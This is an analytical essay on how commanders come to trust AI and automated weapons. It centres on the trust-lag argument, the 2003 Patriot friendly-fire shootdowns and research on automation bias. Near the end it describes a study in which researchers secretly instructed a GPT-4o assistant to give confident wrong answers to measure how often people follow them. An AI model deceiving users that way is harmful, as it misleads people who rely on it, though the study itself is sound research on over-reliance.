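# Commander trust as a limit on how fast militaries adopt AI weapons

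## What does it mean for a commander to trust a weapon, and why might that take time?

Armed forces are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to their weapons and to the software that helps officers choose targets. How much this changes the way they fight depends partly on whether commanders will rely on the new systems in combat. Some analysts think commanders become willing to do so slowly, through use, however good the technology becomes. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthi militants, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because the captain was unsure about using the AI in combat. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributes this account to a defence official who works on bringing AI into service.

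This evidence is thin, because the official was not the captain and Steckler does not name the ship or say how long the delay lasted. Steckler blames a lack of training and doctrine (the official guidance on how to fight with a system), which he thinks erodes trust at the moment of decision. But the captain may have judged well, since a ship in the middle of a shooting campaign is a poor place to try out unfamiliar software. That depends on how good the update was, which the captain had no quick way to find out without using it.

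### The terms

Trust is the willingness to depend on a system when its failure would have serious consequences and its behavior cannot be fully checked in advance. A climber trusts a knot when she puts her weight on a rope that someone else has tied.

The ethics essay *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) follows the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in separating performance trust (is the system capable and reliable?) from moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?). An officer might trust a targeting system to find enemy vehicles every time, but still refuse to use it because it takes no account of the civilians standing next to them. Trust also depends on the mission. In Wood's example, a peacekeeping force may find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while a regular army unit fighting an equal opponent trusts it.

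Reliance is acting on a system's output, or letting the system act, whether or not one trusts it. A lost driver may follow a satnav she doubts because she has nothing better. Crews defending against ballistic missiles can be in the same position. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who spent more than 35 years on air defence systems, chiefly the Patriot missile system. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes ballistic missile engagements as too complex and too short for people to run by hand, so a crew that wants to stop the missile has to let the machine work.

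Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. For example, a cook has calibrated trust in her oven if she has learned that it runs hot and relies on its timer but not its thermostat.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without the checks it needs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where they act on its bad advice. A writer makes an error of omission when she misses "form" for "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it, and an error of commission when she accepts a wrong correction. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The paper's example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*,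 which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Under supervisory control, a machine runs a task while a human monitors it and can intervene, as when a driver uses lane-keeping and cruise control. The driver can look through the windscreen, but the operator of a weapon under supervisory control, as Hawley defines it, learns what is happening from a computer. She therefore depends on a machine for the information she needs to check the machine, which is much of the reason trust is an issue.

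### Whose trust?

"The military trusts the system" can mean at least three things, because different people decide whether to buy a weapon, whether to switch it on and whether to believe what it shows.

A commander authorises a weapon's use and answers for the result, often without ever operating it. Much of the commander's trust therefore rests on crews' accounts and test reports. US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Steckler points out that this leaves plenty of room for argument about what is appropriate. Commanders can also be slow for reasons unrelated to trust in a machine. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Steckler attributes such differences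 to the rules of engagement.

An operator sometimes has only seconds to decide whether to believe the display. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, notes that some operators may default to the AI's output for speed, while others insist on verifying it even when the system reports high confidence. If two allied teams with the same data differ in this way, one will fire while the other is still checking.

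The institution certifies the system based on tests. US law requires field trials under realistic combat conditions to establish whether a weapon suits typical military users. But a certificate is useful only to people who trust the body that issued it. GovCIO Media's *AI Needs Strong Structures to Develop User Trust, Leaders Say* reports that Glen Henshaw, a scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, compared this to Marine training. He said the service does not trust the individual who walks in the door, but "we trust the system to create a Marine". If naval officers trusted AI certification as much as they trust Marine training, the captain in Steckler's story would presumably have installed the update.

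Engineers, lawyers and operators look for different qualities when deciding whether to trust a system. In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025) expects engineers to define a trustworthy system as one that has passed laboratory verification and resists tampering. Lawyers and compliance officers, he thinks, would ask for explainability and a human in the decision. Operators want to know whether it works with bad communications, reduces their mental load and fails gracefully. Plummer, a former Army officer and defence official, wants the operators' standard to be decisive, and wants Congress to make their assessment a formal requirement before production. He worries that programmes now obtain every approval and still produce equipment that nobody uses.

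### The trust-lag argument

The trust lag is the time from when a weapon is technically ready to when commanders rely on it widely and with good reason. The argument below is that human experience sets the length of this lag.

1. A weapon changes how a force fights only if commanders rely on it.
2. Well-founded reliance comes from operational experience, that is, from use of the system by its ordinary crews in combat or in conditions close to it.
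3. That experience accumulates at a pace set by people and events, such as training courses, exercises and wars.

Therefore better AI does not shorten the lag.

A weapon changes little if troops don't use it. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of an advanced targeting assistant, which is useless if its operators distrust its recommendations and ignore them. Steckler saw something similar as an Army aviation officer. The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache attack helicopters with Shadow reconnaissance drones and kept the programme going until 2025, but squadrons that had been ordered to take the drones began leaving them behind when they deployed to combat.

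Hawley, the main authority on how experience leads to well-founded reliance, writes that trust in automation has to develop incrementally from experience and is always specific to the situation. Crews have to learn when they can leave the system alone and when to watch it more closely, and they learn this by working through difficult cases rather than by rehearsing drills. Plummer similarly holds that operators build trust through exercises, deployments and fighting, and cannot build it in conference rooms. Wood, drawing on philosophy, takes a related view. An AI system that adapts to its surroundings on incomplete information will rarely be wholly predictable, so Wood proposes that soldiers start by treating it somewhat as a handler treats a dog, as a partner whose strengths and limits they have to learn.

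Steckler makes the claim about pace most clearly when discussing testing, where he writes that the speed of human evaluators constrains the validation of autonomous systems as much as technical progress does. He also gives an example that doesn't involve AI. The United States agreed in May 2023 to F-16 fighters going to Ukraine, and pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and it took several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before Ukraine could fly them consistently. Part of the delay was due to delivery, and part was due to the time people needed to learn, even though the aircraft was decades old and thoroughly proven.

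Fed Gov Today's *Why the Military Won’t Trust AI Until It Logs Thousands of Hours* (2026) reports that Colonel Kenneth Jones, science and technology director of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, thinks operators will need thousands of operational hours before they fully trust autonomous systems to identify targets, deliver supplies and support combat missions. He compares this to early aviation. His forecast is about operators' attitudes and doesn't establish how many hours would justify their trust.

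The lag also depends on whose hours count. Suppose 3,000 hours are needed and a crew operates its system for 20 hours a week. One crew would need nearly three years, while a hundred crews pooling their records would need a week and a half. The lag may be short if a commander can rely on other people's experience, but pooling helps much less if each crew has to acquire its own feel for the machine, as Hawley's account of expertise suggests. The comparison with aviation does not settle which is the case, since a modern pilot depends on both the pooled record of an aircraft type and her own hours.

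None of the three men quite asserts the conclusion. Hawley complains that the Army trusted Patriot too readily, so he treats slow trust as advice, which an army can ignore. Steckler thinks that soldiers can test cheap drones in the field and that a total war with an equal adversary would lower most barriers to adoption, though he adds that no commander will field equipment that puts friendly forces at unacceptable risk. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the quality of the AI doesn't affect how quickly experience builds up or how much of it a commander needs. Crews might learn a more predictable system sooner, but they might never catch up with one that its makers rewrite every few weeks. If so, faster progress in AI would lengthen the lag.

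*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) offers a rival account of why adoption is slow. Under its adoption-capacity theory, a state adopting a military innovation needs both the money to buy or build it and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. The more organisational change an innovation demands, the more slowly and unevenly it spreads, even among states that can afford it. Steckler draws on this theory, and his diagnosis of the warship captain fits it well, because if the Navy had written the doctrine and trained the crew, the captain might have had no doubts to act on. An organisation can speed up doctrine and training, but it has less control over how soon its officers will have used a system in combat.

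### Does trust follow performance, or run ahead of it?

Commanders may be slow to trust a weapon mostly because it does not yet work well enough. Steckler's own material gives this some support. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that the Apaches could handle, so the crews who left it behind judged it correctly. He also says that fully autonomous systems have not spread because humans still outperform them. If performance is the main obstacle, better AI would remove it.

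Commanders have to see a weapon perform well in the relevant conditions before its performance can persuade them. Trials in clear weather against a passive target are a poor guide to how it will perform in a cluttered sky against an enemy trying to deceive its sensors. Hawley's insistence that trust is specific to the situation applies here, and so does Wood's distinction, since a better hit rate does not show that a system will hold fire near civilians. The performance view looks strongest for cheap systems that soldiers use daily and can discard when they disappoint. It looks weaker for a warship's defences, which may face the most important test only once.

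Other critics object that people trust machines too fast. Kreps observes that AI has gone from research to combat in months, ahead of doctrine and training, and cites India's Akashteer air-defence network, which went into service in 2024 before its procedures were fully settled. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If so, people would rely on better AI sooner and check it less.

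Their own experiment suggests that classroom education may supply some of the calibration that the trust-lag argument attributes only to operational experience. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target-identification task, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of a comparable sample of the public. However, the researchers say they cannot prove that training made the difference, and the cadets were students answering a survey rather than making decisions in combat.

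Cases where commanders trust a weapon quickly seriously weaken the idea that commanders will hold adoption back. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that well-founded reliance takes experience, because a force can rely on a weapon for years before anyone has good grounds to. Hawley thinks the US Army did this after the 1991 Gulf War, when self-congratulation over the Patriot missile system turned into unwarranted trust in its automatic mode. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq.

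## What did the 2003 Patriot shootdowns show about trust?

Patriot is the US Army's main weapon against aircraft and ballistic missiles. A radar tracks objects, a computer classifies them, and a small crew in a van watches the results on screens. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. By 2003 the Army had operated Patriot for nearly two decades and had used it in one war.

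### A mode borrowed from another weapon

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that Patriot's designers had adapted Safeguard's engagement logic. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran the battle mostly without human input. That suited a weapon designed to operate at the edge of space in the opening salvo of a nuclear war, when it would meet few friendly objects and commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

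Hawley worked on Patriot's development studies from the late 1970s. He and his colleagues judged that the automatic mode's logic could not handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably enough for use against aircraft. The mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it was under way. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. The designers had included the mode because they already had it from Safeguard and some Cold War emergency might require it.

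This caution gave way in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Upgrades since 1988 had given Patriot a limited ability to hit such missiles, but the engagements were too fast for semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. The Army announced soon afterwards that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds. Within about a year, the Army cut this claim to 79 per cent of the Scuds launched over Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, according to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003). Slate also cites a General Accounting Office figure of 9 per cent and an Israeli one of 2 per cent. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues were still reviewing the dispute eight years after the war in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999).

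Experts disagreed for years about how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, so the crews can't have learned the number from their screens. The Scuds tended to break up in flight, so an explosion followed by falling debris was poor evidence of a hit. The one unmistakable result was a failure near the end of the war, when a Scud struck a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) recounts that Patriot's tracking lost precision when its computer ran for a long time without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

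Anecdotal reports from 1991 were a quieter warning. Hawley heard of near-misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode, which people blamed on the computer misclassifying the aircraft. No aircraft was lost, and the Army came home proud of the weapon.

### The warning of 1992

In 1992 Hawley was working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defence school. He concluded from the research on automation and his own experience with Patriot that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using automatic mode. He argued this to the people who developed the system and its training but did not persuade them, and he set out his argument in an unpublished paper.

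After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 draft paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. This account comes from Hawley, who has an obvious interest in it. The published version (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco 2005, in *The Human Side of Automation*) discusses the 2003 war, so readers can't use it to check exactly what the draft predicted. It is still credible that the draft gave a general warning, because Hawley had raised the problem of brittleness before 1984.

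The Army meanwhile reduced its crews' experience level and training. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, Hawley (2007) describes a culture that prized "trusting the system without question". A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the test results were not incorporated into training or procedures. Users kept believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

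### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew's display showed it coming straight at them. The crew interrogated it using identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a coded radio signal prompts a friendly aircraft's transponder to reply, but they received no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed both men aboard.

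The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors found by the British board of inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado fit them as it descended to land. The board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so its crew had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without it. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

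The crew therefore had little besides their own display to go on. Before firing, they interrogated the Tornado and got no IFF reply. This check was not independent of the computer's conclusion, because the lack of an IFF reply was one of the characteristics the computer used to identify hostile missiles.

The board also blamed firing doctrine and training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and taught crews little about spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. These findings are the strongest evidence that misplaced trust contributed to the deaths, and the board had no reason to favour Hawley's theories.

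It is less clear how much freedom the crew had to doubt the machine. The British board estimated that they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 review puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement, but the difference matters because a crew with a minute might radio the neighbouring battery, whereas a crew with ten seconds can do little except accept or reject what the screen shows. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that they had complied with the rules but thought the rules were too weak.

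### The F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar's battery. Nobody was hurt. Ding reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars often locked on to them. In his last email home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). Patriot crews had formed a different view of the weapon, because they had been taught that it did not confuse aircraft with missiles.

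The Army's commanders had also become warier. Hawley reports that after the Tornado shootdown they decided to keep batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Patriot could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared on the system near Karbala. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference between radars, and Ding explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and only the launchers'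 standby status was keeping the system from firing. When the order took them off standby, the first available launcher fired.

The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight. The seeker found no ballistic missile, but it found White's F/A-18, which was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

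Officials put more of the blame on the soldiers than Hawley does. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the military investigation traced the Navy jet's shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the published summary stated that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and maintains that the crews in both incidents did what they had been trained to do. It is hard to choose between these accounts without knowing which procedures the soldiers broke. Both may be right if training instilled habits that differed from the written rules.

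The F/A-18 shootdown is a weaker example of excessive trust than the Tornado shootdown, because commanders had already become less trusting of Patriot and added a safeguard. The safeguard failed because the director did not know, or did not remember under pressure, how the system would respond to an ordinary-sounding order. A commander who distrusted Patriot completely could have made the same mistake. To rely on an automated weapon safely, people need to understand what it will do next as well as be sensibly suspicious of it.

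### How often was Patriot wrong?

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the 2003 war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, which gives an error rate of 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, also counted nine missile engagements, and judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful. It lists three friendly-fire incidents because it includes the F-16's attack on the Patriot battery. Ding includes that attack in both the errors and the total, which gives three in 12, or 25 per cent. Hawley's figure is the better measure of how often Patriot's shots were mistaken, because Patriot did not fire in the F-16 incident. The British inquiry dealt only with the Tornado.

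Patriot's error rate looks much lower when measured per observation of a friendly aircraft than per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times and fired on two, the chance of firing on a friendly aircraft at any one observation was one in a million. Yet about two of every 11 targets Patriot engaged were friendly.

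Both numbers are correct, but the second is closer to what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to let the system fire. The second number depends on how many enemies are in the sky as well as on how good the computer is. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles through the same traffic, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, only 0.2 per cent of its engagements would have been friendly fire. The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures were the kind needed under heavy missile attack. In 2003 there were over 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile, so a level of trust that made sense under heavy attack was far too high, even with the same machine.

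### What experience had taught

The Army trusted Patriot more after using it in 1991, but that experience gave it no better reason to do so. This history complicates the common argument that the 2003 shootdowns prove soldiers need long experience with an automated weapon before they rely on it.

One reply is that the Army had the wrong kind of experience. Shooting at Scuds taught it little about how Patriot would behave among thousands of friendly aircraft, and the results were so unclear that people could believe what they liked about them. On this view, the trust-lag argument still holds, but "operational experience" has to mean experience in similar conditions, with honest feedback about failures. Hours of use alone are not enough, and a war provides such experience only by luck.

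The reply leaves out that the best information about Patriot came from tests and research, which had already revealed, without another war, that the automatic mode might shoot down a friendly aircraft. Operational tests had exposed the system's classification errors before 2003, and Hawley's 1992 warning drew heavily on published research. Tests with ordinary crews arguably count as operational experience, but even so, the knowledge existed years before it was needed, and the people at the consoles did not have it. At least part of the delay in reaching well-founded trust came from slowness in passing that knowledge on.

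Most of the soldiers operating Patriot in 2003 had not operated it in 1991. They learned their confidence in the system from instructors and commanders, and they inherited a training programme that rewarded performing drills correctly. Laboratory research on automation bias usually studies people who have watched a machine succeed many times, but soldiers can acquire the same bias from stories told within their institution about a machine's past success.

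Much of this account comes from Hawley, who was both a participant and an analyst. But the British board and the Defense Science Board both reached the same central conclusion, that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system.

### The swing the other way

After White's death the Air Force, which controlled the Army's Patriot units in the field, barred them from engaging anything, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could get permission. The units fired no more missiles, and fortunately Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for them to shoot at.

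The ban did not change the Patriot system itself, which had just stopped all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Air Force may still have been right about the ban, because it was losing aircraft, the enemy had few missiles left, and no one could quickly explain why the system was misidentifying its targets. But the ban mainly protected pilots, and it would have left troops more exposed in a missile attack. When a weapon endangers one service and protects another, the two can disagree about using it even if they agree on how reliable it is.

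In January 2017, nearly 14 years after the shootdowns, Hawley wrote that similar restrictions remained and that the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot. So the military's willingness to depend on Patriot collapsed within days and had not fully returned more than a decade later. An early accident can greatly lengthen the trust lag, so fielding a weapon sooner may not always get commanders to rely on it sooner.

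After the shootdowns, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions, and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors began teaching crews how to question the computer's classifications. For a 2006 test of new Patriot software, the Army also tried a larger command post, because it no longer thought two people in a van could safely run an engagement. But Hawley, who took part in the evaluation, reports that friendly-fire incidents similar to those in Iraq were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. He saw the crews complete their training events without reaching the required standard. In 2017 he wrote that friendly-fire incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

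### Crews who leave before they are good

An obvious remedy is to give crews more time at their consoles. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared how long different organisations take to qualify people for such work. A US Patriot officer could qualify in about eight months and an enlisted operator in about nine, though more than half of the enlisted operator's initial course was about maintenance. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit service before controlling a Patriot on live alert, and an American air traffic controller handling en route traffic needed 28 to 40 months.

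Hawley and his co-authors also cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in a complex job. Eight months at 40 hours a week is about 1,400 hours, and officers spent much of that time on other things. These comparisons show that the US Army prepared its crews quickly, but not that slower preparation prevents shootdowns. They say the Israelis and the air traffic controllers may not have the right answer, and they do not compare error rates.

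Patriot operators did not stay in the role long enough after qualifying to become proficient because, as Hawley wrote in 2017, routine personnel practices kept moving them on. An army can therefore own a weapon for thirty years and still staff it with people in their first or second year. New operators can pick up their predecessors' confidence in the weapon from a few sentences in a classroom, but they have to develop the skill themselves. If each generation leaves before becoming proficient, the trust lag never ends, however long the weapon has been in service.

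Army policy causes that part of the lag. The Army could lengthen postings, create a specialist career track, or at least keep inexperienced people out of key positions in the firing chain, where Hawley says it put them before 2003. These reforms would cost money and disrupt other parts of the service, but they would not require people to learn faster.

### Was the software to blame?

Ding puts the main fault much earlier, in how the Pentagon bought Patriot's software. In the *Texas National Security Review*, he describes a "waterfall" process in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor builds to them, and soldiers try the result near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. The process produces confusing controls, leaves some dangers undiscovered, and makes it hard to fix those that testing reveals. Hawley told an interviewer that an insect landing on one early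 Patriot interface could have changed its settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

On this account, the problem the crews faced in 2003 dated back at least to 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernise the software. Designers had left operators to deal with whatever the computer could not handle, and had tested too late whether they could do it. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because the identification failures left the crews very little time or information to overrule the machine.

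He explains persuasively why Patriot deserved less trust than it got. Nobody should expect a 23-year-old at a console to notice that the system's definition of an anti-radiation missile is too broad. The software should have made it obvious that returning a launcher to ready would start an engagement. Designers who had worked with crews from the beginning might have found both problems.

The argument fits other facts less well. Ding attributes the poor IFF performance to technology that Raytheon developed, whereas the Defense Science Board blamed Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, and did not link Raytheon to the problem. One IFF fault was in the Tornado itself, a British aircraft. Missing codes and delayed radio equipment were failures of deployment. The British board believed that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado, and that waiting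 would probably have saved it. A better-trained crew might well have waited, at least if it really had a minute to do so.

Ding also gives a positive example from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the Air Force planned flights with software from its in-house developer, Kessel Run. The developers had built the software through repeated trials with users, and when the number of flights overloaded it, they made several fixes within 12 hours. This suggests that close contact with users helps developers fix unexpected problems, but it is only one mission, and they had hours to fix a planning program, whereas a fault in an air-defence system could kill someone before anyone could fix it.

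Poor acquisition helps to explain why Patriot's classifications were unreliable, and the Army's training and culture help to explain why crews accepted them anyway. Hawley accepts both explanations, and calls reforming the way the military develops systems an even more daunting task than the engineering. If Ding is right about how much each explanation matters, much of the wait for well-founded trust is a wait for a trustworthy weapon, and better design could shorten it considerably.

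Friendly fire has continued with other air-defence systems. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports the findings the Navy has since published. Not every such case is evidence of excessive trust, because a crew can shoot down the wrong aircraft either by believing a display that is wrong, as with the Tornado, or by disregarding one that is right, as on the *Vincennes*. Telling these cases apart requires establishing what the system showed, what the crew believed and how long they had to check.

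## How quickly do people come to trust automation, and is the trust deserved?

After a shootdown, investigators have to use records and memories to work out what the crew believed. Psychologists who study automation can build the machine themselves, decide in advance when it will be wrong, and ask people after every answer how much they trust it. Their experiments cannot reproduce a war, but they can measure how fast trust grows and whether it matches the machine's reliability.

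Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which defines misuse as relying on a machine when one should not, and disuse as neglecting a machine that would have helped. Taking the battery out of a smoke alarm because cooking keeps setting it off is disuse. The paper also defines abuse as automating a task without thinking about the person left to supervise it. Ding's complaint is essentially that the designers of Patriot's software did this.

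John Lee and Katrina See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, added that trust can be right on average and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a system identifies vehicles correctly 95 per cent of the time by day and 65 per cent at night. An operator who works equal hours of day and night and always expects 80 per cent accuracy is right on average, but she will check the system too much by day and too little at night. Lee and See call this poor resolution: her trust doesn't change when the system's reliability does. Patriot crews had this problem in 2003. They trusted the system's classifications in general, although it was much better at stopping missiles than at recognising friendly aircraft.

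### Ten trials with one failure

A simple model shows how trust might change with use. Suppose a person's trust in a machine is scored from 0 to 100. After each success, her trust rises by a tenth of the gap between its current level and 100. After each failure, it falls by 30 per cent of its current level.

- After a success: new T = T + 0.1 × (100 − T)
- After a failure: new T = 0.7 × T

Suppose she starts at 50 and the machine fails on the sixth of ten trials.

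| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| Trust afterwards | 55 | 60 | 64 | 67 | 70 | 49 | 54 | 59 | 63 | 67 |

The single failure erases everything she gained from five successes. She ends at 67, whereas she would have reached 83 after ten straight successes.

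The order of events also matters. She ends at 75 if the failure comes on the first trial and at 56 if it comes on the last. The machine has been right nine times out of ten in both cases, so at least one of these levels of trust must be wrong. More practice does not fully solve this. If the machine stays 90 per cent reliable, her trust will eventually fluctuate around an average of 75. If trust means the success rate she expects, she will underrate the machine on average, because she gives failures more weight than successes.

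In the model, a failure lowers trust only if the person notices it, which matters a great deal for weapons. If she mistakes the failure on the sixth trial for a success, her trust ends at 83. Patriot crews in 1991 often could not tell from the debris whether they had hit the Scud.

The rates of 10 and 30 per cent are invented, but laboratory work supports the general pattern that failures affect trust more than successes do. No single ratio between the two would fit every case. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) tracked trust through 40 trials with an automated aid and found that the size of each change depended partly on how well the person had done. A success by the aid raised trust more when the person had failed at the task, a moderate difference of about half a standard deviation. A failure by the aid also appeared to lower trust more when the person could have managed without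 it, but that result was not statistically significant.

If this carries over to weapons, operators will gain trust fastest on the tasks they are worst at doing themselves. An air-defence operator looking at a symbol on a screen, unlike a soldier who can identify a tank through binoculars, has no judgement of her own to compare with the computer's. Each apparent success may therefore impress her more, even though she is less able to tell whether it was a success.

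### Following bad advice

To measure automation bias, researchers usually give people deliberately wrong advice and count how many follow it.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy was designing so that controllers could redirect it in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles. When a new target appeared, the controller would have to choose quickly which missile to divert, based on its fuel, warhead and original target. The researchers wanted to know whether the computer should recommend a missile.

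The researchers trained 64 engineering undergraduates for about an hour and a half and made them pass a quiz. Each student then made two decisions using a printed table of missiles and targets. For one decision, the table also had symbols ranking the computer's three preferred missiles. Half of the students who saw the ranking also received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

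The ranking sped up the students' decisions but did not make them significantly more accurate overall. Students who received a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those who received a right one (p = 0.024), but decided just as quickly. This suggests that few of them stopped to weigh the intelligence against the ranking.

The experiment was small, used paper instead of a screen, and gave each student only one aided decision. Its statistics also call for some caution, because the researchers used a test designed for pairs of answers from the same person, but the students who got good advice and those who got bad advice seem to have been different people. Even so, the result worried the researchers enough to change the system's design. In their next prototype, the computer would list every missile able to reach the target but would not recommend one.

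Professionals can make the same mistake. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots with a computer adviser did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran a larger test with a modern chatbot. They gave people seven brain-teasers that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

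In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the assistant to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation either way. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed the assistant's correct answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. In later experiments, the rate for wrong answers was between 72 and 80 per cent among people who received no payment or feedback.

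These figures somewhat exaggerate the assistant's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake without it. A fairer measure is how many questions people got right:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 46% |
| Assistant available and correct | 71% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 32% |

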